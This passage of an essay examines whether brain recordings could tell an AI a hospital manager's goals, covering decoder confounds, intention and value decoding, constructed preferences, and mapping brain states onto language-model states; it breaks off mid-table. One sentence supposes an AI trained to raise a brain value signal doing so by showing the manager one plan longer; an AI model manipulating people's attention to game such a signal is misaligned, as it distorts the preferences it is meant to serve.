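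Once 20% to 30% of the characters were wrong, the models introduced fluent errors more often than they recovered the intended message. The first version of Brain2Qwerty had an average error rate in that range with MEG. The comparison is rough because its mistakes may not resemble simulated typing errors, but it is a good reason not to let an AI agent delete records just because a decoded sentence reads well.

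Language models also account for some of the progress with implants. Yang and colleagues describe a contest in which teams decoded the same recordings of attempted speech. A basic system had a word error rate of 9.8%, and the best later system reduced that to 5.1%. Some of the largest gains came from combining several decoders and using a language model to choose among their outputs.

### Decoders that work without a brain

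Researchers can measure the brain's contribution by replacing the recording with noise. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* for systems meant to turn the EEG of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia into text. They trained and tested the systems on either EEG or random numbers, with and without teacher forcing, which gives the system the correct previous word at each step. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but the correct words aren't available in real use.

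The table shows their results for one language model, BART. The scores are roughly the percentage of output words that appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score without the correct previous words | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 |

The brain recordings made no useful difference to the scores, while teacher forcing nearly tripled them. Without teacher forcing, the systems often began with "He was", whatever the person was reading. One system turned a line from a film review into a sentence about a man who won a seat in the US House of Representatives in 1946. Another language model, T5, scored about a point higher with EEG than with noise, which is too little to help anyone communicate.

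According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo and colleagues later recommended that researchers always compare their decoders with noise and test them without teacher forcing. But *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) finds that several leading systems still depend on teacher forcing in tests and produce nothing useful without it.

Jayalath and Parker Jones found a subtler fault in MEG decoders of heard speech. An influential method takes three seconds of signal from the start of each word and processes all the pieces from a sentence together. The pieces overlap by an amount that reveals how long each word lasted. Because "the" is usually shorter than "hospital", a network can use this to improve its guesses without learning anything from the brain.

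To test this, they replaced the MEG with a synthetic signal that had the same overlaps. The decoder chose the right word from fifty options 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.3% for real brain activity. A version that received only the intervals between words reached 22.9%. When the decoder had to process each piece of MEG separately, its accuracy fell to 9.5%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

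Removing the shortcut made the decoder more useful, because its remaining guesses contained information the language model didn't already have. With a 92-word vocabulary and sentences a patient might need, the word error rate was 66% when the decoder had one recording of each word and 37% when it had five. The decoder was also given the start time of each word and the number of words in the sentence, which a manager thinking about a waiting list wouldn't supply.

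Some decoders of meaning also score nearly as well on noise or shuffled recordings as on real ones. Yang and colleagues describe one that turns MEG into a representation of a whole sentence. Its output scored 0.830 for similarity to the original with real recordings and 0.819 with noise. Another system used light sensors on the heads of four people who were imagining sentences. Its average score for matching words was 24.9 with their real recordings and 21.8 with shuffled ones. The difference was significant for three of the four people, so the system did read something from their brains, but most of the score didn't depend on it.

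### AI copilots

A decoder can also use a prior about what people do instead of what they say. Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles tried this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Four people, one of them paralysed, used EEG to control a cursor and a robot arm. The decoder estimated which way the person wanted to move, while an AI copilot inferred the likely target and helped steer towards it. With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the rate without it, and could use the arm to move a series of blocks, which had been impossible without help.

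This is the only one of these results that concerns a goal, and the goal is very simple. The copilot infers it by combining a rough direction from the EEG with information about the task, such as where the blocks are. If someone wanted to put a block in an unusual place, a strong copilot might pull the arm towards a more obvious one. The experiment might not reveal this, because the researchers set the targets.

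*Human intention inference with a large language model* proposes a more general version, in which a language model uses its world knowledge to infer what a BCI user intends when the brain signal is unreliable. In the hospital, such a copilot might infer from a faint signal that the manager wants to open the operating theatres on Saturday. But it might infer the same thing from the calendar and the length of the waiting list alone, so somebody should run it with a shuffled recording to see whether its suggestions change.

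### Limits on what decoders can read

Most decoders must be trained separately for each user. Training took 30 sentences for the typing implant, ten hours per person for the second Brain2Qwerty, and 16 hours per person for the fMRI decoder. During training, the researchers knew which words the person was typing or hearing. To train a goal decoder the same way, the manager would have to spend hours holding goals in mind that somebody had already written down.

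A decoder that works today may also need adjusting next month, because the signals drift. The man with ALS has an implant that recalibrates its speech decoder in the background as he uses it, but he still has to calibrate the cursor every day. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains that signals from electrodes on the brain's surface might drift less, because each electrode averages over many neurons and losing one neuron matters less.

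The implants that work best cover small patches of cortex involved in movement, so they cannot read most of what the manager knows about patients, budgets and fairness.

Users also have to cooperate. Tang and colleagues found that their fMRI decoder needed cooperation both in training and in use, which protects people from having their thoughts read against their will. The manager would presumably cooperate, but might be tired or thinking about something else. Fatigue lowered decoding accuracy even for the man with ALS, who had good reason to concentrate.

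Finally, many of the best results from recordings made outside the skull come from decoders that choose from a fixed set of options, such as fifty words or a thousand pieces of speech. Such a decoder picks the best match even when none is right. One that chose between a designer's four policies on missed appointments with 90% accuracy in tests would still report one of the four if the manager favoured a fifth, had no view, or was thinking about something else.

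## Whether the brain holds a goal that can be read

Even a perfect decoder can read the hospital manager's goal only if the manager's brain contains a definite one during the recording.

People use the word "goal" for different states. While reading emails, the manager may intend to click "approve" right away on a request for an extra clinic, and the brain is already preparing the click. The manager may also plan to ring the head of surgery on Thursday and not think about it again until then. The manager also cares about fairness, a value that has influenced decisions for years but is inactive while the manager looks for a parking space.

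A recording made during the emails might reveal the click but show nothing about the phone call or fairness. The brain stores long-term information largely in the connections between neurons, whereas BCIs measure activity. Write $C$ for the connections, $s$ for the situation the person is in, and $b$ for the resulting activity:

$$b = F(C, s).$$

A recording captures $b$ only for the situation the manager is in at the time. The manager's policy on missed appointments is how $F$ would respond to a patient who has missed two. To observe that response, someone has to in effect ask the manager a question, by showing or describing such a patient.

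### Intentions to act soon

The best-known attempt to read a goal from a brain scan is *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (Haynes, Sakai and colleagues, 2007). Eight people in an fMRI scanner secretly decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they hadn't seen yet, and held the decision in mind for between 2.7 and 10.8 seconds. The numbers then appeared, followed by four possible answers in random positions, one correct for addition and one for subtraction. Each person's answer revealed the decision. Nobody could know in advance which button to press, so the scan couldn't have detected the brain preparing a particular finger movement.

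A decoder identified the decision 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. The overall level of activity was the same for both decisions, and only the pattern differed. Haynes and colleagues searched many regions and this one gave the best result, so 71% may be somewhat too high.

Once people began calculating, that region no longer revealed the task, but one further back did. In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes explained that the brain has to copy an intention from one region to another before acting on it. A decoder fitted to the manager's plans might therefore stop working when the manager starts carrying them out.

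Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, repeated the task without a scanner. For 11 people, an algorithm given only the previous choice predicted the next one 64% of the time, with a plausible range of 55% to 73%. People who try to choose freely fall into habits, such as switching too often. If brain activity from the last trial lingers, an fMRI decoder could use it and these habits to predict the next choice without reading the new intention. Lages and Jaworska don't think this is enough to dismiss the original result, and Haynes and colleagues reported that their own participants chose randomly. But 50% is a fair baseline only if researchers have ruled out such habits.

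Electrodes inside the brain can read the goal of a movement more directly. In *Cognitive Control Signals for Neural Prosthetics* (Musallam, 2004), three monkeys saw a target flash on a screen and had to remember its position without moving. A decoder guessed the target from 0.9 seconds of brain activity during this period. When the guess was right, a cursor appeared at the target and the monkey got a reward. Most of the electrodes were in parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, where neurons represent the position of a target rather than how to move the arm to it.

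In other sessions, the size of the flash indicated which reward the monkey would get, such as orange juice or water. The decoder could then estimate both the target and whether the monkey expected its preferred reward. Musallam suggests that a similar signal could let carers continuously monitor a paralysed patient's preferences.

These accuracies are easier to compare in bits. If a decoder picks the right one of $N$ equally likely options with probability $P$, and spreads its errors evenly over the others, each reading supplies

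$$I = \log_2 N + P \log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2 \frac{1-P}{N-1} \text{ bits}.$$

The table applies this to both experiments and to a third, from *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales* (Salvaris and Haggard, 2014), which used brain rhythms to read which hand people intended to move.

| What the decoder had to identify | Source | Options | Accuracy | Guessing | Bits per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
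| Add or subtract | Haynes and colleagues | 2 | 71% | 50% | 0.13 |
| Left or right hand | Salvaris and Haggard | 2 | 83% | 50% | 0.34 |
| Target, from 8 parietal neurons | Musallam | 4 | 64% | 25% | 0.50 |
| Target, from 8 parietal neurons | Musallam | 6 | 64% | 17% | 0.79 |
| Target, from 16 neurons in premotor cortex | Musallam | 8 | 68% | 12.5% | 1.18 |
| Target and type of reward | Musallam | 8 | 51% | 12.5% | 0.63 |

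The experimenters fixed the options in advance in every row, and for the monkeys they also chose the target. Picking one of the sixteen interpretations of "get the waiting list down" takes four bits. At 0.13 bits per brain reading, the manager would have to hold a decision in mind at least 30 times, and somebody would still have to write the sixteen interpretations.

*Decoding motor imagery from the posterior parietal cortex of a tetraplegic human* (Aflalo, Kellis and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from the parietal cortex of a man who had been unable to move his limbs for ten years. The experimenters showed him a target, removed it, and asked him to imagine reaching for it. A decoder could identify the target more than 90% of the time from as few as 30 neurons. Of the 124 neurons that responded to position, 19% represented only the goal, 54% only the path to it, and 27% both. One neuron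 became active when he imagined moving his hand to his mouth, but not to his chin or ear.

This is impressively specific and useful for controlling a robot arm, but the goal is a place that somebody else chose. Decoding that the man wanted to move his hand to his mouth wouldn't reveal whether he was hungry or about to cough.

### More abstract goals

In December 2025, researchers at KAIST and IBM reported that the prefrontal cortex keeps goals partly separate from uncertainty. A related paper, *Factorized Prefrontal Geometry of Goal and Uncertainty*, describes people making sequences of choices in an fMRI scanner while the task varied both the goal and the level of uncertainty. The simplest version of the idea is

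$$b \approx g\,\mathbf{u} + h\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $g$ depends on the goal, $h$ depends on the uncertainty, and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are two patterns of activity. If the patterns are completely independent, a decoder can measure $g$ without interference from $h$. In the experiment they were only partly independent. People with clearer and more robust goal patterns also adapted better when the goal changed and were less easily thrown by unlucky outcomes.

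A decoder might therefore be able to follow the manager's goal even as the manager became less sure how to achieve it. But the experiment gave people their goals, so it doesn't show what happens when they have to form their own.

A goal decoder would also have to work outside the laboratory. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* tested whether an fMRI decoder trained on intentions under one set of conditions would work under another. It still worked when people had a different reason for choosing the same action, but not when the context changed. The statistics gave weak to moderate evidence that the brain activity patterns differed between contexts, so the failure was probably not due only to a shortage of data. A manager who trained a decoder on made-up waiting lists in a scanner might find that it failed in a real planning meeting.

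Even the prefrontal cortex's role in remembering goals is less certain than these results suggest. In *Canonical goal-selective representations are absent from prefrontal cortex*, Böhm and Lee (2020) trained rats to run to several possible goals from different starting points and by different routes, after a delay and distractions, so the rats had to remember the goal itself rather than a direction or route. Böhm and Lee found nothing in the rate, order or timing of firing across a large number of prefrontal neurons that identified the current goal. In simpler tasks, a "goal" signal may represent a direction or a route instead. The same ambiguity could affect human experiments in which each goal always goes with one action.

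### A plan for Thursday

In the experiments on adding and reaching, people and monkeys held the goal in mind for seconds. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* explains that psychologists distinguish this from remembering a plan for longer. People may rehearse a short-term intention constantly, but they usually stop thinking about a longer-term one and have to recall it at the right moment. The manager's plan to ring the head of surgery may therefore produce little brain activity to record on Tuesday.

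People sometimes keep a plan mainly outside the brain, by writing a reminder in a diary or leaving a letter by the front door so that they don't have to remember it. An AI with access to the manager's calendar would find Thursday's phone call there more reliably than in a brain scan.

When people do keep a plan active, a decoder may pick up only part of it. *Cognitive Flexibility Improves Memory for Delayed Intentions* describes an experiment in which participants had to remember to respond to a particular face or scene. Decoders could read this target from visual areas but not from the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cortex may represent only that the person has a plan, or its signal may have been too noisy to decode. Either way, the decoders detected what would trigger the plan. In the manager's case, a decoder might pick up the head of surgery's face but not the reason for calling.

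### Whether the brain puts a number on everything

Standing values might be easier to read if the brain converted everything a person cares about into a single quantity. The AI could show the manager two plans and measure which produced more of that quantity in the manager's brain. Many neuroscientists think the brain has such a common currency, and Donoso's hope of training AI on people's values draws on this research.

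There is a lot of evidence that the brain holds a goal that can be read. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes studies in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum reflected how much people valued money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. When people traded money for attractive faces, activity in part of the prefrontal area tracked each person's exchange rate between the two. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can make people indecisive and prone to poor financial decisions, according to *Economic and social values in the brain*.

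Some of these signals also change when an object's value changes but the object doesn't. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reports that neurons in an animal's orbitofrontal cortex respond to a smell linked to a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which monkeys choose between juices. Different groups of neurons in the same area represent the value of each juice on offer, the juice the monkey chooses, and that juice's value. A brain would need these quantities if it made choices by comparing values.

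Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not normally compute such values at all. They accept that it can when it needs to. But nobody has to put a number on an orange and a car to choose between them, and for closer choices people often use shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat may compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are similar. Such a rule can lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of values could produce those choices, because it would require

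$$v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A).$$

The brain could also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Some learning algorithms strengthen any action that turns out better than expected, and they may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These strengths produce the best behaviour, but they don't record that the second action was better than the first or that the fourth was as good as the third.

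The manager might similarly have learned to put urgent operations first without any figure for how many quick operations would outweigh an urgent one. The AI would need that figure to choose between forty quick operations and three urgent ones, and even a perfect recording of the manager's brain couldn't supply it.

Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. This looks like a record of which option the animal prefers, not a value it could use to compare the option with anything else. Value is also hard to separate from attention, effort and the identity of the reward, because researchers infer value from choices, which all of these influence. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a true scale, two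 signs that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

Defenders of the common currency argue that neurons may rescale their responses to fit the available options because they can fire only so fast. Some experiments have also found neurons whose responses stay fairly stable when the options change. Stronger evidence is that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias or disrupt monkeys' choices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues concluded in *Nature* in 2020 that the values encoded in this region help cause economic choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa extended the claim to how those values are compared in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022).

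Experiments that disable the orbitofrontal cortex give less consistent results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that disabling the medial part in rats did not change their economic choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task, which helps the animal predict outcomes. However, *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also carry value signals, so they might compensate when one region is disabled.

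The stimulation experiments make it hard to dismiss value signals as a by-product of choosing. But they mostly involve juice, so they are weak evidence for a scale that also covers fairness. niplav cites Hayden and Niv as a reason to doubt that human values have a single location in the brain.

A decoder might not need the brain to use a common currency, because any signal that correlates with preference would help predict it. But the signal may also correlate with something else, such as attention. Researchers can change people's preferences just by directing their attention, and Hayden and Niv report that this also changes activity in supposed value areas. An AI trained to raise such a signal might do so by showing the manager one plan for longer than the others.

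Value signals also depend on what someone is trying to do. Medical Xpress' *Value and neural representations during goal-directed behavior* (2021) describes an experiment in which the prefrontal cortex represented the usefulness of things differently under different goals. An AI that used value signals to work out the manager's goal might therefore need to know the goal already to interpret them. A second code in the same experiment stayed the same whatever the goal was, so it could help the AI compare values across goals but wouldn't reveal which goal was active.

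### Preferences that form when somebody asks

If people often misreport what they want, a brain recording might be more trustworthy than what they say. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In 3 of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed immediately in only 13% of these trials. Counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26%. In the remaining trials, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes mentioning a feature that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

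Later experiments with different materials found the same effect. Shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In a 2012 survey about moral questions, 69% of people accepted at least one of two answers that the researchers had secretly reversed.

Some of the more dramatic claims have been harder to replicate. In Sweden, altering people's answers to a political survey shifted how they said they would vote, but Andrés Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift in Argentina in 2017. Their participants also had less confidence in altered answers even when they didn't notice the change, and strongly held views were much harder to alter. So some trace of the original preference may survive, and a brain recording might detect it. That would be an advantage over asking people what they want, though asking how confident they were also revealed the trace.

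Choice blindness shows that people can be wrong about what they chose a minute ago. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggested, more radically, that people often construct a preference at the moment they have to express it, a view Hayden and Niv endorse. In their experiments, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. If they had looked up a stored value, the two answers would have matched. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that this mismatch was an artefact of poorly designed experiments, but found that the mismatch persisted.

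Some demonstrations have held up less well, including the effect of social security numbers on what people will pay, which Armstrong and Mindermann cited. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reported that when they repeated a related experiment on annoying sounds, the effect was much weaker than in the original.

Constructed preferences aren't necessarily arbitrary. Most people would refuse to swap their house for an orange, however the question was worded. But when two plans are close in value, a decoder could get one answer if the AI asked the manager to choose between them and another if it asked how much each was worth, and both recordings could be accurate.

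### When a person's own states disagree

Suppose a patient's son has phoned the manager six times today and shouted. The manager feels a strong urge to move the patient up the list to stop the calls. But on Monday the manager decided to keep everyone in order. With an hour to think, the manager would notice that patients without pushy relatives tend to wait longest, and would want to move some of them up instead. The urge, the plan and the considered view all belong to the manager, and each leads to a different list.

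Neuroscience can help distinguish these states. *Behavioral change*, for example, contrasts brain systems that produce automatic responses, some of them learned through conditioning, with the prefrontal cortex, which supports voluntary action. A decoder might one day report both how strong the urge was and that it conflicted with a plan. The AI would still have to decide how much each should count. One way to write the decision is to give each action $x$ a score,

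$$S(x) = w_u\,u(x) + w_p\,p(x) + w_r\,r(x),$$

where $u$, $p$ and $r$ measure the support from the urge, the plan and reflection. Say moving the mother up gets 8 from the urge, −3 from the plan and −4 from reflection. With equal weights of 1, the total is 1 and the AI moves her. If the urge counts for half as much, the total is −3 and she stays where she is. The recording is the same in both cases.

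Choosing the weights means making a value judgement about which part of a person should have authority over what happens. Signal strength can't settle that, because an urge may be strong just when someone most wants to resist it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Reading that craving accurately would not give an AI a good reason to supply the drug.

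The AI could look for the manager's own opinion about the weights. But that opinion is another state that may also change when the manager is tired, and someone has to decide that it should prevail over the others. If nobody decides this openly, the designers may decide it by accident. A decoder trained on immediate reactions gives the urge most of the weight because urges are easier to record than reflections that haven't happened yet.

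Reflection can go wrong, even though it seems the obvious choice. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave the example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck's considered view comes from the slave-owning society he grew up in, and his sympathy for Jim is a much better guide. Perhaps the manager's wince at a policy that looks fair on paper should be taken as seriously.

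In many everyday tasks, the conflict doesn't arise. Someone steering a wheelchair towards the kitchen feels like going there, plans to go there and would still want to on reflection, so a decoder can read whichever state is easiest. Much of the manager's work is similar, such as finding a room for a clinic or moving a clashing appointment. An AI could handle these tasks without a theory of which state counts, and pause when the signals disagreed or when other people would bear the consequences. For someone who can't speak or move, that would cover much of ordinary life. The manager could simply type a short request for the same tasks, and would have more use for help with the decision about the mother and the quieter patients.

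## Whether an AI's state can be matched to a brain's

Suppose the hospital manager has decided which patients should go first, and a device has recorded brain activity that reflects the decision. Coupling would turn that recording into a state of the AI and keep the two matched as both change. But the recording is a list of numbers describing voltages or blood oxygen, while the AI's state is a list of numbers describing artificial neurons. The lists have different lengths, and there is no natural way to match the numbers in one with those in the other.

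### Learning a translation from examples

Researchers usually deal with this by learning a translation from examples. They record someone's brain while the person hears a sentence and write the result as $x$. They give a language model the same sentence and write its internal activity as $y$. After many sentences, they look for the table of weights, $W$, that makes

$$\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

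as small as possible. The first term measures how far the translated brain activity lands from the model's activity. The second penalises large weights, so that $W$ doesn't simply memorise the noise in the examples.

The penalty matters because recordings are scarce. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) fits similar maps between brains and language features, using a scanner that takes an image every two seconds, so an hour yields 1,800 examples. If $x$ contained 10,000 measurement points, each number in $y$ would need 10,000 weights. Without a penalty, infinitely many versions of $W$ would fit the examples perfectly, and most would fail on a new sentence. Researchers therefore test the map on a story they left out of the fitting, for instance by checking whether $Wx$ is closer to the correct $y$ than to the $y$ of another sentence.

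The choice of examples limits what the translation can convey. Here every $y$ is the AI's response to a sentence, so $W$ learns to put the AI into a state it could have reached by reading. When the manager silently thinks about the waiting list, the best result is the state that a well-written instruction would have produced. The manager doesn't have to write the instruction, but the translation still depends on language because it was trained on sentences. Films could replace the sentences if the AI can process them, and the translation would then depend on shared experience. Either way, training requires showing the person and the AI the same thing. Nobody can show an AI the manager's unspoken sense that a queue is unfair, so there is no $y$ to pair with it.

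A linear map can go somewhat beyond its examples. If it has been fitted to "unfair" and "unkind" separately, it will translate a brain pattern halfway between them into a state halfway between the AI's two states, even if no word exists for the mixture. This is probably the most promising way to send something that language can't express. But the result couldn't be tested in the usual way, which requires a known $y$, and the AI might never have been in such a state before.

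### Whether different brains share a code

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that thoughts can pass directly between brains, because each brain develops its own way of representing higher-level content, whereas computers store data in standard formats. Which neurons represent "fairness" depends on a person's experiences, genes and luck, and the pattern spreads over large, overlapping areas. So no simple neuron-to-neuron mapping could carry a thought from one brain to another. People get around this by using language as a shared convention. Bostrom accepted that an interface could do the translating instead, but thought that building one would probably require human-level AI. This objection is weaker now than in 2014, because engineers have far more capable AI to help them.

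Two brains can also use different patterns and still arrange them in the same way. Imagine two people with just two measurement points each. In the first person, a dog produces the activity (1, 0) and a chair produces (0, 1). In the second, a dog produces (0, 1) and a chair produces (−1, 0), where a minus sign means activity below average. The numbers don't match, but a quarter turn,

$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a),$$

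carries the first person's patterns exactly onto the second's. If a wolf then produces (0.9, 0.1) in the first person, the turn predicts (−0.1, 0.9) in the second, and researchers can check whether it is right.

In 2011, James Haxby and colleagues aligned brain activity across people with a method they called hyperalignment. They recorded people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in an fMRI scanner, then rotated each person's activity patterns in a high-dimensional space until the responses to the same moments lined up. They used half of the film for the alignment. For the other half, they used other people's recordings to identify which 18 seconds someone was watching, out of more than 1,000 possibilities. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 32% when they matched the brains by anatomy alone.

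Language decoders transfer between people too. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, applied decoders trained on two people, with ten hours of stories each, to a third person. They first fitted a linear map that predicted the first two people's brain activity from the third's. The table shows how closely the decoded text matched the meaning of a new story.

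| Data from the person being decoded | Score, in standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes of stories, using other people's decoders | 9.2 |
| 70 minutes of silent films, using other people's decoders | 8.3 |
| 10 hours of stories, using the person's own decoder | 15.3 |

Silent films worked nearly as well as stories, even though the decoder was tested on a story. Airhart (2025) reports in *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* that, after a later version of the study, Alexander Huth concluded that the decoder reads "something above the level of language". That would be encouraging for a manager who has no word for their idea of fairness. But people may silently describe a film to themselves as they watch it. A reviewer of *Modality-Agnostic Decoding of Vision and Language from fMRI* objected to a similar experiment on the grounds that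 inner speech and mental pictures could produce the overlap between vision and language without any abstract code.

The transfer also creates a privacy problem. Tang and Huth note that people may no longer be able to tell from the data they provide what others can decode from it. Someone who agreed only to watch cartoons in a scanner would have supplied enough data to adapt a language decoder.

These results show that Bostrom underestimated how much a simple map could recover, but they don't refute his point about neurons. Each measurement point in Tang and Huth's scans covers a cube 2.6 mm across, which holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Two brains could match at that scale and still differ in the finer detail that separates "unfair" from "fair but unkind".

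Transfer also favours whatever people have in common, because the map is trained to reproduce how another person's brain responded to the same story. If the manager's idea of fairness is unusual, the other brain may have no counterpart for the unusual part, and the decoder would output the ordinary idea. The remedy is to record more from the manager. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which had 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, found that more data from one person improved decoding more than data from additional people did.

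### Whether brains and networks share one

Coupling a brain to a machine requires a match between them, and some evidence suggests that very different systems arrive at similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that artificial networks trained on different data are developing increasingly similar representations because they all model the same world.

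To measure the match between networks $A$ and $B$, they found the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and counted how many were the same:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Huh and colleagues gave language models captions and vision models the pictures they described, and the better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. The trend is stronger evidence for their hypothesis than the size of the match.

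If two systems arranged their representations in exactly the same shape, a translator between them might not need paired examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, without data on which embeddings came from the same text. The training rewarded translations that resembled the target model's own embeddings, preserved the distances between texts, and returned to the starting point when translated back. The translated embeddings pointed in nearly the right direction, with a similarity to the correct ones of up to 0.92 out of 1.

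For brains, this would remove the need to show the person and the machine the same sentences. But it would require a large, clean sample from each, covering similar material, and the manager can supply only a few thousand noisy scans. Shape alone can also be ambiguous. If the ideas around "fair" were arranged just like those around "unfair", flipping the whole space would swap the two while preserving every distance. As with the cells that respond to tea, a few labels in the manager's own words would show which was which.

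Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) compared brains with a language model more directly in *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts*. They recorded brain activity from five pairs of epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on their brains, as each pair talked face to face. They gave a transcript to GPT-2, an early language model, and took its representation of each word in context. They then fitted a map from these representations to the speaker's brain activity, and the same map also predicted activity in the listener's brain. It predicted the speaker's activity best about a quarter of a second before each word, and the listener's about a quarter of a second after. About half the words occurred only once in a conversation, so the map couldn't have worked just by memorising words.

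An earlier version, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (Zada, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), checked the result by replacing GPT-2's representations. Random numbers predicted almost nothing, and an untrained GPT-2 did much worse than the trained one. The relation between the speaker's map and the listener's was also specific to each conversation, so a map fitted while the manager talks about holidays might need refitting for a discussion of surgery. GPT-2's state came from the transcript, so the experiment compared a brain with a model that had already received the words.

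Simple confounds can also produce an impressive match. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), by Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues, examined widely used datasets. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Some earlier studies had put neighbouring scans in both the training and the test data. In that setup, a feature that recorded only closeness in time beat the language models. After Feghhi and colleagues fixed this, the length and position of each sentence accounted for everything that untrained models predicted in one dataset. Those two features and the ordinary meanings of individual words together accounted for most of what a trained model predicted. Zada and colleagues tested on whole stretches of conversation that they had left out of training, which avoids most of the timing problem.

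The same fault affects a result that Donoso cites as evidence that brain data can improve AI. In 2017 Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported using EEG to help a network recognise pictures. They had shown all the pictures in each category in one block, so a decoder could identify the category from slow changes in the signal over the session. Ren Li and colleagues later showed the pictures in random order, and accuracy fell to about chance. The original team disputed how much the blocks had mattered.

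Tuning a model on brain data is a better test of whether the match is useful, because researchers can then check whether a closer match improves the model's performance. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) cites evidence from 2019 that making a language model more brain-like can improve its performance. In another 2025 paper, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva trained speech models to predict the fMRI responses of people listening to stories. The tuned models matched language areas of the brain better, relied less on the sound of words, and did better on tests of meaning.

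Moussa and Toneva then tuned models on several people at once. Predicting a new person's brain responses then took about a fifth as much data, and the match improved by up to 50%. A tuned model could therefore be better suited to coupling, since it would start closer to the manager's brain. But the plot is most of what people have in common when they hear the same story, and none of these tests involved a listener's own goals.

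### Networks that exchange internal states

Engineers have connected artificial networks in roughly the way that coupling would connect a person to an AI. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word in a key-value cache, which it uses when writing. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) passed this cache from one model to another. The second model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 3 to 5 percentage points higher than when the first model sent it text, and the exchange was about two and a half times as fast.

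The original caches of two models lay far apart, even when both came from the same family. Fu and colleagues had to train a translator for each pair, usually on 500,000 examples of text. They also had to decide how the translated state should enter the receiver. If $h$ is the receiver's state and $s$ the sharer's, their design is roughly

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + g\,F(h, s),$$

where $F$ is the trained translator and $g$ is a gate that can shut the message out of some layers. Replacing $h$ outright gave an average accuracy of 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four answers. Adding the message to $h$ raised accuracy to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to 48.0%. An AI whose state was simply overwritten from the manager's brain would probably break in the same way. It would need to keep its own knowledge of the appointment system and add what came from the manager.

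A higher score doesn't prove that the message got through, because training the translator might help the receiver whatever the message contains. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the receiver a message about a different question. The table shows the results for science questions, with the same two models in both rows.

| Method | Right message | Message about another question | No message |
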